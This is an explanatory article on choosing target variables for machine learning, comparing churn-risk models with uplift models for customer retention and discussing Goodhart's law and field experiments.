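# Choosing the target variable in machine learning: proxy outcomes, intermediate quantities and Goodhart's law

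## Background: goals, decisions and what a model is trained to predict

In machine learning, the target variable is the recorded quantity that people train a model to predict or to maximise. Its value for one case, such as one customer or one payment, is that case's label. Choosing the target variable takes judgement because the outcome an organisation wants is seldom recorded in its database. For example, a telephone company wants more profit from the customers who stay with it, but its records hold calls, bills and cancellation dates. Its analysts therefore train the model on a column that seems close enough. The model may predict that column very well without increasing profit much.

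*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) describes prediction systems in public services, including courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices. Some of these systems did not improve people's lives even though the models were accurate on their training data. A badly chosen target is only one possible reason. In one large pilot, a tool recommended employment programmes by their estimated effect on each jobseeker, which is close to an ideal target, but caseworkers largely ignored it.

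### Supervised learning

The usual way to build such a model is supervised learning. Analysts gather past cases whose outcome they already know. For each case i they have features x_i, meaning whatever was on file at the moment of prediction (tariff, length of contract, calls to the helpline), and a label y_i, say 1 for a customer who left and 0 for one who stayed. An algorithm then searches a family of functions for the one, f, whose outputs f(x_i) miss the labels by least, and a loss function defines "least". Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, write the search with a squared loss and a penalty:

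minimise over f: Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λR(f)

The penalty R(f) is larger for functions that vary more from one sample of data to the next, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Analysts choose λ by fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest. With labels of 0 and 1, the function with the lowest expected squared loss is the probability that the label is 1 given the features, which is why a churn model's score can be read as a customer's risk of leaving.

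An early example of this recipe is Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, which sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes and adjusted its coefficients whenever it put an image in the wrong class (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). Then as now, "wrong" meant that the output disagreed with the label. The formula doesn't include the reason for predicting y, so if an analyst replaces the cancellation column with a column of complaints, the same code runs and returns a model of complaints.

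### A retention campaign

Churn is when a customer leaves a service in a given period. Suppose a firm that sells a monthly subscription is losing more customers than it would like, and its retention team plans to call some customers and offer them a discount. The firm's goal, meaning what its owner wants to achieve, is more profit from customers who stay. The discount call is the intervention. A targeting policy is a rule for who receives an intervention, such as "call everyone above a certain score". A proxy is a measurable quantity that the firm uses in place of the goal, and the target variable of its model is nearly always a proxy. An intermediate outcome is a proxy that comes before the goal in time or in a causal chain, as a click comes before a purchase.

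A risk score alone doesn't keep a student enrolled. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps from a person's features to a score, then to a category such as "high risk", then to somebody's decision, and finally to an outcome. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system in schools suggested that it had weak effects or none. The studies differ in design and in the students' ages, so comparing them can't isolate a cause, but the comparison suggests that the results depend a lot on what happens after the prediction.

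### From usage to profit

The firm has at least four candidates for its target variable. The table lists them from the easiest to record to the closest to the goal.

| Candidate target | Data it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in usage | Logs of calls, logins or orders | Whether the customer goes on to leave |
| Cancellation | Account records up to the end of the period | Whether an offer would change the customer's mind |
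| Cancellation prevented by the offer | Outcomes for customers who got the offer and for comparable customers who did not, ideally chosen by lot | What the rescue costs and what the customer is worth |
| Profit gained by the offer | The same comparison, plus the cost of a call, the cost of the discount and each customer's future value | Slower effects, such as customers who learn to threaten to leave |

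A fall in usage can be measured sooner than cancellation. Usage logs build up within weeks for every customer, and the team can retrain the model as often as it likes. But some customers use a service less because they are on holiday, and others leave without using it less first because they are moving house. Cancellation shows directly that a customer has left, but the team has to wait longer for it. A business without contracts, such as an online shop, also has to set an arbitrary number of months without a purchase that counts as leaving.

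The step from cancellation to prevented cancellation is the hardest because no database records which cancellations were prevented. A customer who took the discount and stayed may have been about to leave, or may have been happy already. The step still matters because, as *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) argues, the business wants to reduce churn, which is a different task from predicting it.

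Using profit as the target adds money to the same comparison. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) describes a firm that pays a contact cost for every customer it calls and an incentive cost only when the customer accepts, and weighs both against the customer's lifetime value. The firm can look up the cost of a call but has to forecast lifetime value, so profit, the target closest to the goal, depends on another model with its own errors.

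In the 2014 blog post *Optimizing things*, the engineer Erik Bernhardsson describes a longer chain of the same kind. The builders of a film recommender minimise squared error on star ratings, hoping that lower error will bring users back and that returning users will raise shareholder value, whose gradient nobody can compute. Bernhardsson wants a proxy to correlate with the final goal, allow independent trials, give quick results and have little noise. The model's loss does very well on everything except the correlation. A two-week live test, by contrast, yields roughly one bit of information, namely which version won. Bernhardsson concludes that a more biased measure is often worth having if it gives results sooner. That seems right for a recommender that a team can test again next month, but it is riskier for a retention campaign, where the bias can be large enough to make a harmful call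 look sensible.

### Potential outcomes

To talk about prevented cancellations at all, one needs a notation for things that did not happen. Statisticians have one in the potential-outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974, and which *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) applies to an insurance company's campaign to keep its policyholders. Each customer has two outcomes in prospect: Y(0), what the customer will do if no offer comes, and Y(1), what the customer will do if one does. Let 1 stand for leaving and 0 for staying. For customers with features x:

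S0(x) = probability that Y(0) = 1

S1(x) = probability that Y(1) = 1

U(x) = S0(x) − S1(x)

S0(x) is the baseline risk, the probability of leaving if the firm does nothing. S1(x) is the same probability if the firm makes the offer. U(x) is the treatment effect, or uplift: the fall in the probability of leaving that the offer causes. If U(x) is negative, the offer drives people out. (Raji and colleagues subtract the other way round, Y(1) minus Y(0), so with leaving coded as 1 a helpful offer would get a negative number in their notation.)

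Two outcomes with two possible values make four kinds of customer, and marketers have names for them. Persuadables leave without the offer and stay with it. Sure things stay either way and lost causes leave either way. Sleeping dogs stay unless somebody rings them; perhaps they had been meaning to cancel, and the call reminds them. Baseline risk lumps persuadables together with lost causes. The risk under the offer lumps lost causes together with sleeping dogs. Subtract one from the other and the lost causes drop out:

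U(x) = share of persuadables − share of sleeping dogs

A group of customers can therefore have a very high S0(x) but a U(x) of zero if they are all lost causes. U(x) can also be zero when a group contains many persuadables and an equal number of sleeping dogs, which is a reason to keep looking for features that tell them apart.

The firm can never observe both outcomes for the same customer. It sees Y(1) if the customer gets the call and Y(0) if not, a limit that statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. An individual customer therefore has no label for U, and the firm can estimate it only by comparing groups. If the firm chooses at random whom to call, then among customers with features x, it can estimate S0(x) from those who weren't called and S1(x) from those who were. Old campaign records are a poorer source because the team probably called the customers it was most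 worried about, who would already have differed from the rest.

A risk model estimates S0(x), and its policy makes the offer wherever S0(x) is above a threshold. An effect model estimates U(x), and its policy applies a threshold to U(x) instead. Raji and colleagues give the same two rules for public services. They want organisations to debate openly which one to use, whereas many now use whichever rule came with the tool they adopted. They note that ranking homeless people by baseline risk when allocating housing reflects a wish to protect the worst-off. A firm with a list of subscribers has no such duty, so its only reasons to use S0(x) are that S0(x) is easier to estimate or happens to pick the right people. S0(x) doesn't always pick the right people. In the online shop studied in *Segment Discovery* (2024), messages to customers with low retention scores tended to do more harm than good.

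### Umbrellas and rain dances

Many decisions don't need U. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with one person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work, and another who faces a drought and wonders whether to invest in a rain dance. The first person only needs to know the chance of rain, but the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even the best forecast can't show.

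Their algebra is short. Let X0 be the decision, Y the outcome and π(X0, Y) the payoff. The gain from changing the decision slightly is

dπ/dX0 = ∂π/∂X0 + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X0)

The term ∂π/∂X0 is the action's direct effect on the payoff at a given value of Y. The decision-maker knows the payoff function but not Y, so they need a forecast of Y. Carrying an umbrella, for example, is worthwhile only if it rains. The term ∂Y/∂X0 is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it takes causal evidence. Umbrellas don't alter the weather, so ∂Y/∂X0 is zero and the decision requires only a forecast. The case for a rain dance depends only on its effect on the weather, because the dance has no direct effect on the payoff (∂π/∂X0 is zero).

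Forecasts of the umbrella kind, where the decision does not affect the predicted outcome, have a long commercial history. One example is the pricing of life annuities, since the price does not affect how long the buyer lives. In 1692 William III of England was raising money for a war by selling life annuities at fourteen times the yearly payout, a price too low for young buyers and too high for old ones. Hardt and Recht describe how the astronomer Edmond Halley used birth and death records from Breslau to work out the odds of dying at each age, then derived a price from them.

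Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so for a patient who dies within the year the operation brings mostly pain and expense. They trained a model on 65,395 operations to predict which patients would die, and tested it on 32,695 others. They then simulated giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other eligible patients. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and free $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

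This is an umbrella problem partly because they chose the label carefully. Surgery can itself kill, mostly soon afterwards, so they left out deaths in the first month and predicted death between one month and twelve. Including the early deaths would have mixed the patient's prospects with the effect of the operation. They also looked for signs that the riskiest patients had the most to gain, which might have justified operating on them, but visits to doctors for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

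Business decisions sort themselves along the same line, though few of them land neatly on one side.

A grocer deciding how many loaves to order faces a similar problem to the person with the umbrella. The order has little influence on tomorrow's demand for bread, but its payoff depends on that demand, so a forecast is enough. The label still needs some thought, because the till records sales. When the bread runs out, sales understate demand, and a grocer who relies on a model trained on them will order too little again.

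Fraud review at a bank is similar. Reviewing a payment doesn't change whether it is fraudulent, and the review is worth the time only if it is. Multiplying the probability of fraud by the sum at stake is therefore a sensible way to rank a single day's queue. Over months, however, fraudsters notice which payments get through and change what they do, so the bank's policy does affect the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues mention the same complication for police and regulators who change the algorithms behind their monitoring.

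Retention offers are like rain dances in that the call is worth making because of its effect on the outcome, here U(x), the effect on whether the customer leaves. But a discount also has a direct cost, which depends on what the customer would have done anyway, since the money is wasted on someone who would have stayed. Both terms of the derivative therefore matter, and a firm that knows only S0(x) is missing the causal term.

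Advertising decisions also depend on what the action causes, but marketers often treat them as if a forecast of the outcome were enough. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) describes the standard procedure: a firm mails an offer to a small pilot group, trains a classifier on who bought, and mails the people whom the classifier rates most likely to buy. Some of them would have bought without the letter. Others meant to buy and found the letter annoying. From the pilot data, the firm can estimate how likely people are to buy once they have the letter, which corresponds to S1 in the churn notation. To learn what the letter added, it would also need a group that wasn't mailed. The choice of target can change whether a forecast is enough. A website that earns money per click can use a forecast of clicks, because nobody can click on an advertisement that isn't there, so the predicted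 clicks are all due to the advertisement. An advertiser who wants purchases can't do the same, because some people would buy without the advertisement.

Kleinberg and colleagues list finding the highest-risk young people for targeted interventions as a prediction problem. That looks doubtful under their own formula, because such an intervention is meant to change the outcome, and ∂Y/∂X0 measures that change. Ranking by risk is correct only if the young people at highest risk also benefit most. That may well be true, but it is a causal assumption that needs checking. Raji and colleagues say more carefully that prediction is enough when the decision-maker already knows how the decision changes the outcome, as with umbrellas.

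### Goodhart's law

A measure can also become misleading once people start trying to improve it. Suppose the firm judges its retention desk by the share of contacted customers who stay. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* points out that the desk then does best by calling "sure things", customers who would have stayed anyway. This raises the share but spends the budget without reducing churn. People often cite Goodhart's law when they criticize measures like this.

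Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968. The Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable, and the results, published in 1970, suggested that it had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used them as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending in 1971, since a stable response to interest rates would let it rely on interest rates alone. Banks then competed hard for deposits, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money (£M3) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it, while the one for a narrower measure of money, M1, stayed stable. Something similar happened in most developed countries, and the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for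 the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

He turned that observation into a joking footnote in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney. In the usual wording, any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His own 1997 version is stricter, since it refers specifically to governments and omits "tend to", so the regularity simply collapses. In another first-person account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. His description of central banks there also fits the retention campaign: they had adopted money growth as an intermediate variable that they might be able to manage, in pursuit of the final objective of lower inflation.

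The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is about the worth of a single measure and allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities and leaves room for some regularities to survive. Her "target" is also a figure that people have to hit, while a target variable is a column that a model has to predict, although a firm can easily use the same column for both.

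Goodhart himself has since applied the law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse a prediction model trained on unmanipulated data and then applied to people who can alter their features at a cost, as a borrower might before applying for credit. The more weight the model gives a feature, the more people gain by altering it, and these alterations make the predictions too favourable. Manipulation is one of several ways a measure can fail, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

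The basic churn failure can occur without any of them. A model that sends the retention team to lost causes has S0(x) as its target, and S0(x) differed from U(x) before anyone acted on it, so the campaign can disappoint even if no customer games anything. By contrast, Goodhart's demand-for-money function fit the data until the authorities began relying on it. A firm can catch the churn mistake with a single randomised trial before launch. A proxy like Goodhart's would have passed such a trial, and only continued measurement after launch would have revealed its failure.

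## Predicting who will leave compared with preventing it

Two customers can have the same churn score and react to an offer in opposite ways, because the score reflects only Y(0). The table lists the four customer types by both outcomes, where 1 means leaving and 0 means staying.

| Type | Y(0), without the offer | Y(1), with the offer | Y(0) − Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
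| Sure thing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost cause | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do-not-disturb | 0 | 1 | −1 |

"Do-not-disturb" is another name for a sleeping dog. The last column shows the offer's effect on one customer. *Metalearners for uplift modeling* (Verbeke and Jaroszewicz, 2022) gives the ideal calling order that follows from these values: persuadables first, then lost causes and sure things in any order, and do-not-disturbs last.

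### What a churn score leaves open

S1(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so U(x) can lie anywhere between S0(x) − 1 and S0(x). If a group of 100 customers with a 40% risk of leaving contains 30 persuadables, 10 lost causes and 60 sure things, the offer cuts churn from 40% to 10%. If it contains 5 persuadables, 35 lost causes, 10 do-not-disturbs and 50 sure things, the offer raises churn to 45%. A perfect churn model gives both groups the same score. S0(x) only limits how much the offer can help, since an offer can't save more than 5% of a group in which only 5% would leave.

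*Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, a 2007 paper for mobile operators from Nicholas Radcliffe's consultancy, Stochastic Solutions, plots each customer on a chart. The horizontal axis is the customer's chance of leaving without a retention call (S0), and the vertical axis is the chance of leaving after one (S1). If a firm calls everyone above a certain S0, it calls many customers who are likely to leave even if called. The customers worth calling are towards the bottom right, where S0 is high and S1 is low.

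Some firms have no estimate of S0. If a firm already calls nearly all its high-risk customers, its records show only what such people do after a call, so a churn model trained on those records estimates S1. S1 is a worse guide than S0 because the customers with a high S1 are lost causes and do-not-disturbs, whom the offer can't persuade to stay. Stochastic Solutions adds that analysts sometimes mix records of customers who were called with records of those who weren't. Anyone who inherits a churn model should therefore find out whether the customers in its training data had received calls.

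A randomised trial lets a firm estimate both S0(x) and S1(x), but not how many customers belong to each type. *A churn prediction dataset from the telecom sector* (Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues, 2023) covers 11,896 customers from three campaigns that the telephone company Orange Belgium ran in late 2020. The company selected the customers with the highest predicted risk, randomly assigned some to a control group, and had a call centre offer the others a deal or a new tariff. Within two months, 3.6% of the uncontacted customers and 3.4% of the contacted ones had left. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.2 percentage points between groups of this size.

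From these data Verhelst and colleagues estimate that 93.1% of the customers were sure things, 3.5% persuadables, 3.2% do-not-disturbs and only 0.1% lost causes. On those figures, the calls drove away almost as many customers as they kept. But the method multiplies each customer's two estimated probabilities, which assumes that among customers with the same features, those who would leave without a call are no more likely than the others to leave after one. That is hard to believe of customers who are about to move abroad, since they would probably leave either way. The features also predicted churn so poorly that the estimates come almost entirely from the two overall rates: 3.6% × 96.6% gives the 3.5% persuadables, and 3.6% × 3.4% gives the 0.1% lost causes. The trial's results are equally compatible with 0.2% persuadables, 3.4% lost causes and no do-not-disturbs. A firm can still decide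 whom to call without knowing these shares, because U(x) depends only on each customer's two probabilities of leaving.

### Four groups and 10,000 offers

Suppose a firm has 40,000 customers in four groups of 10,000 and can afford 10,000 offers.

| Group | Churn without the offer (S0) | Churn with the offer (S1) | Effect (U) | Customers saved if the whole group gets the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
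| A | 40% | 42% | −2 points | −200 |
| B | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 800 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 0 |
| D | 10% | 7% | 3 points | 300 |

If the firm does nothing, 7,500 customers leave. With a perfect risk model, one that gives the four values of S0 exactly, the firm makes all its offers to group A, where 4,200 people leave instead of 4,000, and the total rises to 7,700. With a perfect effect model, the firm makes its offers to group B, where 1,200 leave instead of 2,000, and the total falls to 6,700. Choosing the 10,000 customers at random would also work better than using the risk model, because the firm would reach about 2,500 people in each group and save about 225 customers.

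A larger budget narrows the gap. With 20,000 offers, the firm saves 600 customers if it chooses them by risk (groups A and B) and 1,100 if it chooses them by effect (groups B and D). With 40,000 offers, every customer gets one under either model, and the firm saves 900, which is 200 fewer than it would save with 20,000 offers to groups B and D.

Better churn prediction would not change these numbers, because the risk model already has S0 exactly right. A cruder model that put group A's risk at 30% or 55% would also rank A first and lead to the same 200 lost customers. A test of predictive accuracy would favour the perfect model, even though both models lead to the same calls.

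This argument has a limit. If the firm knew for certain which individuals were about to leave, rather than just the rate in each group, its list would contain only persuadables and lost causes, so no call could drive anyone away. In the example, it would make 7,500 offers and save at least 1,100 people. Real churn models are far less accurate. Verhelst and colleagues estimate that the features in the Orange Belgium data accounted for about half of one percent of the uncertainty about who would leave without a call.

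A firm can be most certain that a customer intends to leave when the customer calls to cancel. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues (2017) call responding at this point reactive retention in *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management*. The firm doesn't have to guess who is at risk, but it can't keep every customer. They also complain that researchers have put "an inordinate amount of effort" into predicting churn and paid less attention to whom to target, when, and with what incentive.

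Stochastic Solutions reports that many operators were shocked to find segments like Group A, in which a discount offer puts customers off, once they began using control groups. High-risk customers are often unhappy with the price, the service or the handset and stay only out of lethargy, so a call can prompt them to leave. Some people resent the call itself. Others had forgotten that their contract was about to end, and a reminder may lead even fairly satisfied customers to look around. If dissatisfaction raises both the risk of leaving and the chance that a call drives the customer away, the customers at the top of a risk ranking may be among the worst to call.

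### Training an effect model on a pilot

To find group B, the firm has to test the offer. It draws a random sample of customers, makes the offer to some of them at random, waits a few months and records who has left. It then trains a model on this pilot to estimate U(x) from the features recorded before the offer, and applies the model to the customers outside the pilot.

The simplest method uses two ordinary churn models. One learns from the pilot customers who got no offer, the other from those who did, and the analyst subtracts their predictions (the hats mark estimates):

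Û(x) = Ŝ0(x) − Ŝ1(x)

Verbeke and Jaroszewicz call this the T-learner. It is easy to build because either model can use any classification method. Its weakness, as *Uplift Regression* (2019) explains, is that each model is trained to predict churn within its own group rather than the difference between the groups. A feature that raises S0 and S1 equally can dominate both models and then cancel out in the subtraction. According to Stochastic Solutions, the method "often works very badly in practice".

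An offer's effect is also harder to estimate than a baseline risk, because it is the difference between two estimates, and when those estimates are independent, their variances add. Suppose the pilot includes 1,000 customers from each of the four groups, and half of each 1,000 get the offer. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of group A's baseline risk is then about 2.2 points, small enough to distinguish A's 40% from B's 20%. The standard error of A's effect is about 3.1 points, larger than the effect itself, which is −2 points. The firm would learn that group B responds well, because B's effect of 8 points is large compared with its standard error of 2.3, but it could not be sure that the offer harms group A. Cutting the standard error of A's effect to one point would take about 4,800 customers with the offer and another 4,800 without, nearly the whole group.

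Analysts can also train one model on the entire pilot, with the offer as an extra feature t that equals 1 for customers who got it. They then compare the model's predictions for t = 0 and t = 1. In a linear version with a single feature x,

S(x, t) = β0 + β1x + β2t + β3xt

and the estimated uplift is −(β2 + β3x). The last term, the interaction, is essential. Without it every customer would have the same estimated effect, and the firm would have no basis for choosing among them.

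When one group in the pilot is much larger than the other, Verbeke and Jaroszewicz suggest the X-learner. It uses the same two churn models to estimate the outcome each customer would have had in the other group. The estimated effect is Ŝ0(x_i) − Y_i for a customer who got the offer and Y_i − Ŝ1(x_i) for one who didn't. The analyst then trains new models on these differences and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

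Another method keeps an ordinary classifier and changes its target variable. Suppose each pilot customer had an even chance of getting the offer. Let a new label Z equal 1 for customers who got the offer and stayed, and also for customers who got no offer and left. Let it equal 0 for everyone else. Then

P(Z = 1 | x) = ½(1 − S1(x)) + ½S0(x) = ½ + ½U(x)

and therefore U(x) = 2P(Z = 1 | x) − 1. In group B the probability is 54%, which gives back the effect of 8 points. For any single customer Z means little, since a sure thing who happened to get the offer also has Z = 1. Averaged over many customers, though, it gives the right answer, so the analyst has a column to train on. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Stability-Aware Uplift Policy Selection for Customer Retention*, count such "transformed outcomes" among the classical approaches, along with the two-model method and uplift trees.

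An uplift tree is built to find differences in the offer's effect directly. An ordinary decision tree divides customers by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they joined more than two years ago, and at each step the algorithm picks the question that best separates leavers from stayers. For an uplift tree, the algorithm computes the offer's effect on each side of every possible split, as churn without the offer minus churn with it, and favours splits where the two effects differ widely. If each split could separate one group from the rest, an ordinary tree would first separate group A, which has a churn rate of 40% compared with an average of 11.7% elsewhere. An uplift tree would first separate group B, where the effect is 8 percentage points compared with an average of a third of a point elsewhere.

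A single tree can change a lot when a few customers are added to or removed from the pilot, so analysts usually grow hundreds of trees on random subsets of the data and average their estimates. In a causal forest, which is one version of this method, each tree uses one part of its data to choose the splits and a separate part to estimate the effects within the resulting groups. If the same customers were used for both steps, the tree would tend to choose groups in which the offer had looked good by chance, and would then overestimate the offer's effect in those groups.

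*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a causal forest in use at a subscription business that had been targeting every customer with a retention score below 0.391. The forest, trained on a full set of customer features, ranked customers by the effect of targeting them better than a different type of model that used only the retention score. The area under the uplift curve, which measures the quality of that ranking, was 0.00355 for the forest and 0.00231 for the other model. The models differed in both algorithm and features, so it is unclear which made the difference. The new policy targeted only 6.47% of customers and improved retention one month later. Customers with very low retention scores had responded badly to the messages. Customers with very low scores responded similarly in the *Segment Discovery* experiment, but those with scores above 0.6 hardly reacted, so raising the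 threshold there would mostly have added customers who would have stayed anyway.

Effect models can also give inconsistent results. Pacella and colleagues retrained several on different random splits of a telephone company's customer data, with simulated responses to an offer. The most profitable policy often selected quite different customers from one run to the next. A manager who has to defend a call list may reasonably prefer a slightly less profitable policy that picks roughly the same people each time.

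### A recommendation that raised churn

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a field experiment at a South American mobile operator in which a well-meant call to customers backfired. The customers had plans with a fixed amount of monthly credit, and many kept running out and buying more at a worse rate. The operator hoped that moving them to a larger plan would save them money and make them stay. Of the 64,147 customers in the study, 54,089 were randomly chosen to get a phone call recommending one of the two largest plans, with $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they accepted. The other 10,058 got no call. Based on past usage, every customer in the study would have paid less on at least one of the two plans.

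Only 828 people accepted the offer. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the contacted customers left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a standard error of 0.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It amounts to nearly 2,000 extra departures, more than twice the number of people who accepted. Among the customers who stayed, average spending changed by the same amount in both groups.

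The fair comparison is between everyone the operator tried to persuade and everyone it left alone. Looking only at the 828 customers who accepted would make the campaign seem successful, because their churn was 5.9%, slightly below the control group's 6.4%, and their spending held up better. But customers who were thinking of leaving had little reason to accept a bigger plan, so those who accepted were already less likely to leave.

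Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the call broke the customers' inertia. People often stay on a plan because they never think about changing it, and once they learn how easy it is to switch plans, they may look at other companies too. To test this without the effect of the $15 credit, the researchers looked at the people who had turned the offer down. Of these, 8.18% changed plan anyway, compared with 6.54% of the control group. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the kind of customer who tends to refuse. This evidence is indirect, because they could not see whether the customers who left had joined a competitor.

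The other explanation is that the call drew customers' attention to how much they had been overspending. The harm varied with past usage, which is consistent with this explanation. The call raised churn by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose monthly spending was irregular and by 2.7 points among those whose spending was steady. The increase was 4.6 points among customers whose usage had been falling and 2.4 points among those whose usage had been rising.

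To check whether customers were leaving simply because they disliked hearing from their phone company, the researchers looked at another of the operator's campaigns, a text message offering a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Churn was 0.54% among those who declined and 0.41% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. This doesn't rule out irritation as a cause, because a text is less intrusive than a call and fewer than 40 people in that control group left, too few to detect a modest effect.

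In the plan experiment, the operator chose whom to call at random from heavy spenders who had been customers for more than seven months and had received no recent promotions. It didn't use a risk score. The result is therefore evidence that contact can do harm, but it can't show that targeting by risk fails. Testing that would require comparing the call's effect on high-risk and low-risk customers.

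Ascarza and colleagues say that the call did more harm to customers who were already more likely to leave, but the data on uncontacted customers give this little support. More than four-fifths of the customers in the experiment received the call, so the features that predict churn across the whole sample partly reflect reactions to it. Churn hardly varied within the control group. It was 6.7% among irregular spenders and 6.1% among steady ones, and 6.3% among customers whose usage was falling and 6.6% among those whose usage was rising. The researchers also compared four smaller segments of about 2,565 customers each, defined by how irregular a customer's spending was and how far it exceeded the plan.

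| Segment | Churn without the call | Churn with the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular spending, small excess | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 points |
| Irregular spending, large excess | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 points |
| Steady spending, small excess | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 points |
| Steady spending, large excess | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 points |

The steady spenders with a small excess had the highest churn without the call and were the only segment in which the call seemed to help. A firm choosing among these four segments by baseline risk would therefore have picked the best one, but largely by luck. Each segment had only about 400 uncontacted customers, and the differences in their churn are within the range of chance. The apparent benefit of 0.7 points is also within that range, but the two large increases in churn are not. Here S0 varied little while the effect differed by about eight points,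 so baseline risk would have done little to predict who would react badly.

### Ranking the same customers by risk and by response

Industry analysts were already working on the comparison that wasn't possible in the plan experiment. In 1999, Radcliffe and a co-author had published a method for modelling differences in response. By 2007, according to the consultancy Stochastic Solutions, mobile operators usually ranked customers by churn risk multiplied by their value. The consultancy wanted them to replace churn risk with "savability", its name for U(x), and gave two clients as examples.

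The first client, a European operator, ran a campaign that reduced churn. The rate was 30% in a control group of 10,000 and 25% among 20,000 contacted customers. The consultants ranked customers by the campaign's estimated effect on them and found that contacting only the top three-quarters or so would have cut overall churn by six points instead of five. Contacting the top 45% would have matched the result of contacting everyone.

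The second client, in the United States, had contacted a million customers and raised their churn from 9% to 10%. The operator's first remedy was to stop the campaign, but contacting only the most responsive 30% would have lowered churn by one point across the whole customer base, or by more than three points within that group. The calls to the next 50% cancelled this gain, and the calls to the last 20% raised churn by a further point overall, or about five points within that group. These are a consultancy's accounts of its own work, and they compare targeting by effect with calling everybody, so they don't show how well a risk ranking would have performed.

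Eva Ascarza's 2018 paper "Retention Futility" directly compared predicting who will leave with preventing it, using two field experiments. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Both chose the recipients at random. Ascarza then used a random forest to estimate how each customer's response depended on their history with the firm.

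Neither firm ran a risk-based campaign and a response-based campaign side by side. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison comes from simulations on the two datasets. These simulations are credible because the offers were originally assigned at random. An analyst can therefore rank the customers by risk, take the top slice, and compare those in it who got the offer with those who didn't, then do the same with a ranking by estimated response. A sound test uses customers who weren't in the models' training data, because otherwise chance errors in the estimates would make the response ranking look better than it is.

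In 2023, the American Marketing Association gave the paper an award for its long-term contribution. The award committee reported that churn was 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower when companies targeted customers by response instead of by risk. It added that targeting the customers most likely to leave sometimes raised churn, as in group A of the worked example. This comparison is stronger evidence against risk targeting than the plan experiment because both rankings cover the same customers and the same offer. However, it covers only two offers, a gift and some phone credit, and a different incentive could appeal to different people.

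Orange Belgium chose which customers to call by their risk of leaving, and the calls had almost no effect on average. This result alone doesn't prove that the company called the wrong people, because it made no offers to customers with lower risk scores, who might have responded just as little.

Few studies compared churn models and uplift models on equal terms. In *Why you should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift modeling*, Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke (2021) point out that earlier studies had judged the two kinds of model by different measures, so their results could not be compared. They proposed a common measure, the highest profit that a retention campaign could earn with a given model, and applied it to customer data from the bank ING. The uplift models made the campaign more profitable than the churn models did. However, one bank's data cannot justify advice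 as strong as the paper's title, and in the Orange Belgium data an ordinary churn model did at least as well as the uplift models.

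## When a risk model still chooses better than an effect model

An ordinary churn model can match or beat uplift models, as it did in the Orange Belgium data, because an effect model sometimes estimates the right quantity, U(x), very badly. The firm would then do better with a risk model, which estimates the wrong quantity, S0(x), but often estimates it well.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, which remains on average over many training samples, and variance, which comes from the particular sample used for training. A churn score is a biased estimate of the effect because it leaves out S1(x). An effect estimate combines the errors of two churn estimates, so it usually has more variance than a churn score.

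Suppose a firm can make an offer to its customers on monthly contracts or to those on yearly contracts, but not both. The offer would cut churn from 20% to 17% among monthly customers and from 10% to 8% among yearly ones, so targeting the monthly customers is better by one percentage point. The firm doesn't know this and runs a pilot in which 500 customers of each kind get the offer and 500 don't. The difference between the two estimated effects has a standard error of about 3 points, so the firm will wrongly prefer the yearly customers about 37% of the time. If it simply picks the group with the higher churn, it will almost always choose correctly, because the gap in baseline risk is 10 points with a standard error of only 2.2. The firm would need a pilot of about 50,000 people to reduce the error rate of the effect comparison to 5%.

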